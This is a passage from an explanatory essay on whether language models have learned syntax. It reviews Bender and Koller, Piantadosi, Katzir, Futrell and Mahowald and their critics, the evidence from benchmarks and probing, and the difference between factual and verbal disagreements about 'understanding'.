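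It is also unclear what result would count against the argument. Bender and Koller discuss translation programs that learn from separate texts in two languages, without any translated examples. They say that if such programs became as accurate as those trained on translations, their conclusion would seem to be contradicted. They then suggest that this result could instead show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. If every success can be reinterpreted this way, the argument no longer yields predictions about tests and is only a definition of meaning.

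The sensible advice current chatbots give about bears doesn't refute the argument either, because their training goes beyond form. *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2025) describes further training stages in which developers give a model feedback on its behaviour. Many models now also learn from pictures.

For a similar reason, the argument doesn't apply to most GLUE scores. Bender and Koller exempt models trained on tasks such as inference, where each example is labeled with a relation of meaning, such as "entailment". They base their doubts about BERT's scores on experiments instead, including HANS. They add that when a system scores above the rate at which human annotators agree, the task probably contains accidental patterns. On that view, the fact that models outscored people on GLUE in 2019 was evidence of flaws in the benchmark.

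The argument also does not apply to syntax. Word order, agreement and nesting are matters of form, and Bender and Koller allow that a model could perhaps learn syntax from form alone. Their octopus would presumably write grammatical English. One can therefore accept their argument and still believe that BERT acquired syntax.

### Grammar and reasoning come apart

Kyle Mahowald, Anna Ivanova and colleagues made a related distinction between formal and functional competence in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2024). Formal competence is knowledge of a language's rules and regularities, while functional competence is the ability to use language in the world, which also takes reasoning, factual knowledge and a sense of what other people know. In people, the two rely largely on different parts of the brain. Some patients with severe aphasia, a loss of language after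 brain damage, can hardly produce or follow a sentence but can still do arithmetic and solve logic problems.

A model's mastery of syntax doesn't show that it understands language. A model may have excellent grammar and still get basic facts wrong, as GPT-2 seemed to when it gave a man as many legs as a dog. Pythia-12b learned the grammar of *let alone* long before it learned the phrase's meaning.

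Aphasia is weaker evidence against the reverse inference, from understanding to syntax. Patients with aphasia do arithmetic with numerals rather than English sentences, so their success doesn't show that anyone could pass a reading test without grammar. The evidence that this is possible comes from BoW-BERT, which did well on MNLI with the words in random order.

Models now reason much better than they did when Mahowald and colleagues were writing. Futrell and Mahowald call the gains striking and attribute them partly to reinforcement learning and to extra computation while the model writes its answer. These gains are consistent with the distinction, which allows for a model having both abilities. But they make a high score on a reasoning test harder to interpret, because the ability to reason may come from a stage of training that had little to do with learning grammar.

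### Piantadosi against generative grammar

Piantadosi uses the models' success to argue against generative grammar, the tradition that Noam Chomsky founded. It explains language by formal rules and holds that children are born with some of the principles behind those rules.

1. Generative grammarians held that a learner needs certain principles built in, such as limits on where a question word can come from.
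2. Nobody built these principles into language models.
3. The models learned grammar anyway.
4. So a learner doesn't need to have them built in.

He also claims that a trained model is itself a theory of language. Suppose a physicist doesn't know whether gravity weakens with distance or with the square of distance. She can write one equation that covers both:

F(r, α) = α × (1/r) + (1 − α) × (1/r²)

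If the measurements fit best when α is close to 0, they favour the second law, so adjusting a number has decided between two theories. Training a network adjusts billions of numbers, which he sees as searching a vast space of theories of language for the one that best predicts text. He complains that generative grammarians haven't put their theories through any such comparison. A version of GPT-2 had scored nearly 90 per cent on SyntaxGym, a collection of grammar tests, and as far as he could tell nobody had tested a grammar from Chomsky's current programme on it.

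Some generative linguists share part of this complaint. According to Ramchand (2025), Cristiano Chesi wants generative grammarians to state their models precisely enough to compare them with language models on a standard dataset. In *Generative linguistics, Large Language Models, and the social nature of scientific success*, Hao (2025) replies that the field's crisis reflects its limited social ambitions and has little to do with rigour.

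Line 3 assumes that the model has acquired syntax, which is what has to be shown. If a model had passed its grammar tests by using surface cues, its success would not be evidence about whether grammar is learnable. The argument therefore depends on the evidence from minimal pairs and interventions and can't add to it.

### Katzir's reply

Katzir (2023), in *Why Large Language Models Are Poor Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, argues that a model proposed as a theory of human language should at least learn what people learn from as much text as people get. His main example is a rule that the linguist John Ross described in 1967. If two clauses joined by *and* describe the same noun, and the first has a gap where that noun would go, the second must have one too. So *the singer that Mary met and that John will talk to Ed about arrived* is grammatical. Adding *his new idea* after *about*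 fills the second gap and makes the sentence ungrammatical. In April 2023 Katzir gave GPT-4 a similar pair, and it preferred the ungrammatical version, calling it clearer and more informative. Katzir and two co-authors had earlier found that four other models also failed on this rule.

A chatbot's answer is weak evidence about its grammar, as the comparison of questions with probabilities showed, and Katzir presents the exchange only as an illustration. He says his argument would still hold if a later model answered correctly after reading even more text, because it concerns how much data a learner needs. Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023) make the same objection in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, noting that children learn language from several orders of magnitude less data.

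Piantadosi's conclusion is limited because the models show only that a learner with an enormous amount of text can do without built-in principles of grammar, and a child doesn't have that much text. Piantadosi replies that models may need most of that text for facts and word meanings, and cites work in which models trained on 10 to 100 million words already encoded most of the syntactic features tested. That amount is roughly comparable to what a child hears. But the small networks that Yedetore and colleagues trained on speech to children formed questions by the wrong rule. More experiments with training sets about as large as a child's input can settle this part of the dispute.

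Katzir also points to patterns that hold across languages. No known language has a word like *every* or *most* that would make a sentence such as *gleeb boys smoke* mean that there are more boys than smokers. The meaning itself is ordinary, since the verb *outnumber* expresses it. Katzir thinks an inborn bias explains the gap and that nothing in a language model would explain it. Piantadosi suggests that more general pressures, such as ease of learning, could be the cause, but Katzir answers that the studies Piantadosi cites don't derive this particular pattern.

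If Katzir is right on all these points, language models are poor theories of human linguistic ability, but they could still have syntax. He doesn't claim that they lack it, and he accepts that GPT-4 generally seems to parse nested clauses correctly. His argument is evidence against the claim that a model's grammar resembles a speaker's, but much weaker evidence against the claim that the model uses structure at all.

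### Futrell and Mahowald, and their critics

Futrell and Mahowald look for a position between these two. They hold that models have learned real grammatical structure and that linguists can learn from how the models did it, but that models don't replace linguistic theory. The journal published their article with 25 commentaries and a response.

The harshest critics, Johan Bolhuis and three colleagues, call the models useless for linguistics. They argue that a language model computes probabilities over strings of words, whereas the human mind builds nested structures of thought. Futrell and Mahowald answer that this confuses what a system learns from with what it can represent. Children hear a stream of sound, and nobody concludes that they can represent only sounds. Probability is also compatible with structure, since linguists have long used grammars that build nested phrases and give each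 one a probability. This answer shows convincingly that a model could have nested structure, but finding out whether a given model does takes experiments like the exchange of internal states in Pythia.

Ben Ambridge, who studies how children learn language, accepts that the models have acquired grammar but thinks they did it without abstract rules or categories, except in a very diffuse sense. He takes this as proof that such rules are unnecessary. Tom McCoy suggests in his commentary that models may instead succeed because they have learned the structures that generative grammarians describe. Both are explaining the same fluent prose, so it is not a good basis for choosing between their views.

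Bjarki Ármannsson and two colleagues object that the evidence is nearly all from English. They tested models on a pattern of gender agreement inside Icelandic noun phrases. Native speakers accepted 99 per cent of the correct sentences and 0.3 per cent of the incorrect ones. The best model was right 57 per cent of the time, and almost all the others did worse than chance. Children appear to master the pattern after hearing at most 20 million words, while the largest Icelandic collection available online has about 2.6 billion. The models dated from 2024, so newer ones may do better. But the pattern is common and has no known exceptions, so failing on it is more worrying than failing on a rare construction. Futrell and Mahowald agree that the shortcoming is real and put other languages near the top of their research agenda. They add that it would be very surprising if English were the only language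 a network could learn.

The sharpest remaining dispute concerns "impossible" languages, which have rules that no human language is thought to have, such as placing a marker a fixed number of words after the verb. Jeffrey Bowers and Jeff Mitchell argue that models learn many of these as easily as real languages and so lack the biases of a human learner. Futrell and Mahowald point to experiments, including one of their own, in which English was easier for a model than every altered version. Both sides cite the same study, in which German speakers learned real rules of Italian and impossible ones. Bolhuis and colleagues stress that a brain region important for language responded differently to the impossible rules, while Futrell and Mahowald stress that people learned those rules about as quickly and accurately as the real ones. A model that could learn an impossible language might still have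 learned the syntax of English.

### From the same behaviour to the same mechanism

A model that worked as people do would behave as people do, but a model could also behave that way while working differently, just as a person can get wet without swimming. Jon Rawski and Lucie Baumont, two of Piantadosi's critics, accuse him of ignoring this. Olivia Guest and Andrea Martin make the same point about studies that compare neural networks with brains, which often treat a network's success at predicting the data as evidence that the brain works like the network.

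Piantadosi accepts that his inference isn't deductive but replies that hardly any inference in science is. An engineer who finds that thermodynamics predicts how a steam engine behaves has more reason to believe thermodynamics, even though another theory might predict the same. He is right that the evidence isn't worthless just because the inference isn't deductive. Its strength depends, as with any test score, on how likely the same behaviour would be under a different mechanism. Researchers have built systems that score highly on MNLI without using word order, so high scores on that test are known to be likely under a different mechanism. Nobody has built a system without syntax that handles agreement across nested clauses, let alone agreement in both orders and in constructions with gaps.

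Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins argue that a problem with many competing constraints has few solutions, so different systems that solve it should resemble each other. Programmers know dozens of ways to sort a list of numbers, which is an easy problem, but vision is hard, and networks trained to recognise objects develop stages that resemble those in a monkey's visual system. Futrell and Mahowald apply this principle to language. If using language is hard in this sense, models and people should have some mechanisms in common. The same principle gives a reason to distrust GLUE, since a task that a bag-of-words model can nearly solve has many solutions, and solving it reveals little about the mechanism used.

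Philip Resnik doubts that the principle applies. In his commentary he imagines aliens who learn to write by reading everything people have ever written, and asks why anyone would expect their brains to work like ours. Sharks and dolphins both have to find prey, but sharks sense electric fields and dolphins listen for echoes. Futrell and Mahowald respond that dolphin researchers would still learn a great deal from a shark whose brain they could examine freely. That is probably true, but it defends a weaker claim than the one Resnik attacked. Researchers can learn from a shark because it works differently from a dolphin, but then its behaviour doesn't show how a dolphin works.

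### Raising the bar

Defenders of the models complain, with some justification, that critics change the test whenever a model passes it. In 2015 a group including Chomsky claimed that statistical methods couldn't distinguish *how many cars did they ask if the mechanics fixed?* from *how many mechanics did they ask if fixed the cars?* unless someone built in the right structures. Later models handle many such contrasts. Piantadosi notes that critics used to say grammar was impossible to learn from text and now object that models can learn too much, including impossible languages.

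In one recent test, a model must pretend that *glart* is both a noun for a group of aliens and a verb meaning "to please", then say whether *glarts glarts glart glart glarts glarts* is grammatical. Futrell and Mahowald, both professional linguists, weren't sure of the answer, but they report that the latest versions of ChatGPT and Claude handled the question very well. Even if the models had failed, it would have been odd to conclude that they lacked a grammar most people share, since most people would fail too.

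A harder test can still be fair. HANS was harder than MNLI because it ruled out a shortcut that worked on MNLI, so passing it would mean something different. A new test is reasonable if its designer can say which alternative explanation it excludes and if ordinary speakers pass it. Futrell and Mahowald sensibly warn against treating models' present limits as permanent, but defenders of the models should still accept a current model's failure as evidence about that model.

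### When an internal state represents something

Behavioural tests don't establish how a model produces its answers, so many researchers hope to find syntax inside the network. To do that, they need to decide when an internal state represents a grammatical property rather than merely varying with it. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed three conditions in 2023. The state must carry information about the property, the model must use that information in its task, and it must be possible for the state to misrepresent the property.

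The first two conditions correspond to probes and interventions. The third distinguishes a representation, which can be mistaken, from a mere correlate. For example, a thermometer can give the wrong temperature. The length of a metal bar also varies with temperature, but it can't be wrong unless someone uses the bar as a thermometer. An experimenter can test this condition by setting the state to a false value and checking whether the model then behaves as if the value were true.

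Gemma's state for grammatical number does well by these standards, since when Ferrando and Costa-jussà gave it a wrong value, the model tended to choose the verb that matched that value. The phrase boundaries in BERT's final states fail the second condition, since deleting them did not harm its predictions. Whole parse trees are harder to judge. When Tucker and colleagues imposed trees on BERT, they changed its answers to questions but not its judgements of inference, so the same model design may represent a tree for one task and not for another.

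Futrell and Mahowald's example of an ideal discovery is a single neuron that is positive whenever one word c-commands another and negative otherwise. C-command is a relation between positions in a syntactic tree. In *Mary's brother admires himself*, the phrase *Mary's brother* c-commands *himself*, but *Mary*, inside that phrase, does not, which is why *himself* can't refer to Mary even if Mary is a man's name. Finding such a neuron would be strong evidence that c-command is useful for predicting English and that a network can learn it without being given it. Failing to find one would show much less, because the researchers might have used the wrong method, the model might manage without c-command, or people might manage without it too.

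They don't expect to find a neuron or direction that corresponds exactly to a grammatical category such as subject, and they don't think syntax depends on one. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that a pattern is real if describing a system in terms of it makes prediction much simpler. Aliens who could predict a woman's movements from her atoms alone would still miss something if they didn't know that she wants coffee and believes the café sells it. Dennett also notes that people believe the moon isn't made of cheese even if they have never had the thought, so a belief needn't be a particular item in the head. Grammatical subjects may be real in the same way, in a brain or in a network, even if nothing there matches them exactly.

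This view sets a lower standard than Harding's. On Dennett's account, a model has a rule of agreement if that rule best describes its behaviour, however the model produces it. But a surface rule may describe the behaviour just as well. BERT's answers on HANS fitted the overlap rule much better than any syntactic one, and researchers found this out only by writing sentences for which the two kinds of rule give different answers. Looking inside the model can also mislead, because a sufficiently flexible method can find structure that isn't there, as distributed alignment search did in an untrained network.

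### Disputes about facts and disputes about words

One way to tell the two kinds of dispute apart is to ask whether both sides would still disagree if they knew the result of every possible experiment. If so, they disagree about what a word means.

Some questions about language models are factual, such as how much text a network needs to learn English grammar, whether models can learn Icelandic agreement, and whether their mechanisms resemble the brain's. Ambridge and McCoy also disagree partly about facts, because a mechanism that works across many constructions would favour McCoy's view. But the mechanism for gaps in Pythia covers most constructions and weakens on the rest, and one of the two could call a mechanism like that a rule while the other called it a diffuse pattern, without either being wrong about the network. People can also disagree about whether a model has syntax because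 they mean different things by the word. There is plenty of evidence that some models have it if it means sensitivity to sentence structure, but someone who means a speaker's inborn system for building sentences will deny that any language model does.

The dispute over the octopus is partly about how to define meaning. Bender and Koller could agree with Piantadosi that a model trained on text knows how *coconut* relates to thousands of other words but can't pick out a coconut on a beach. They would still disagree about whether it understands the word. A claim that a model "understands" is therefore easier to assess if the speaker names the ability. Picking out the coconut, working out what A wants when she writes about the bear, and saying who chased whom in *the dog chased the cat* are different abilities, and only a test of the last is a test of syntax.
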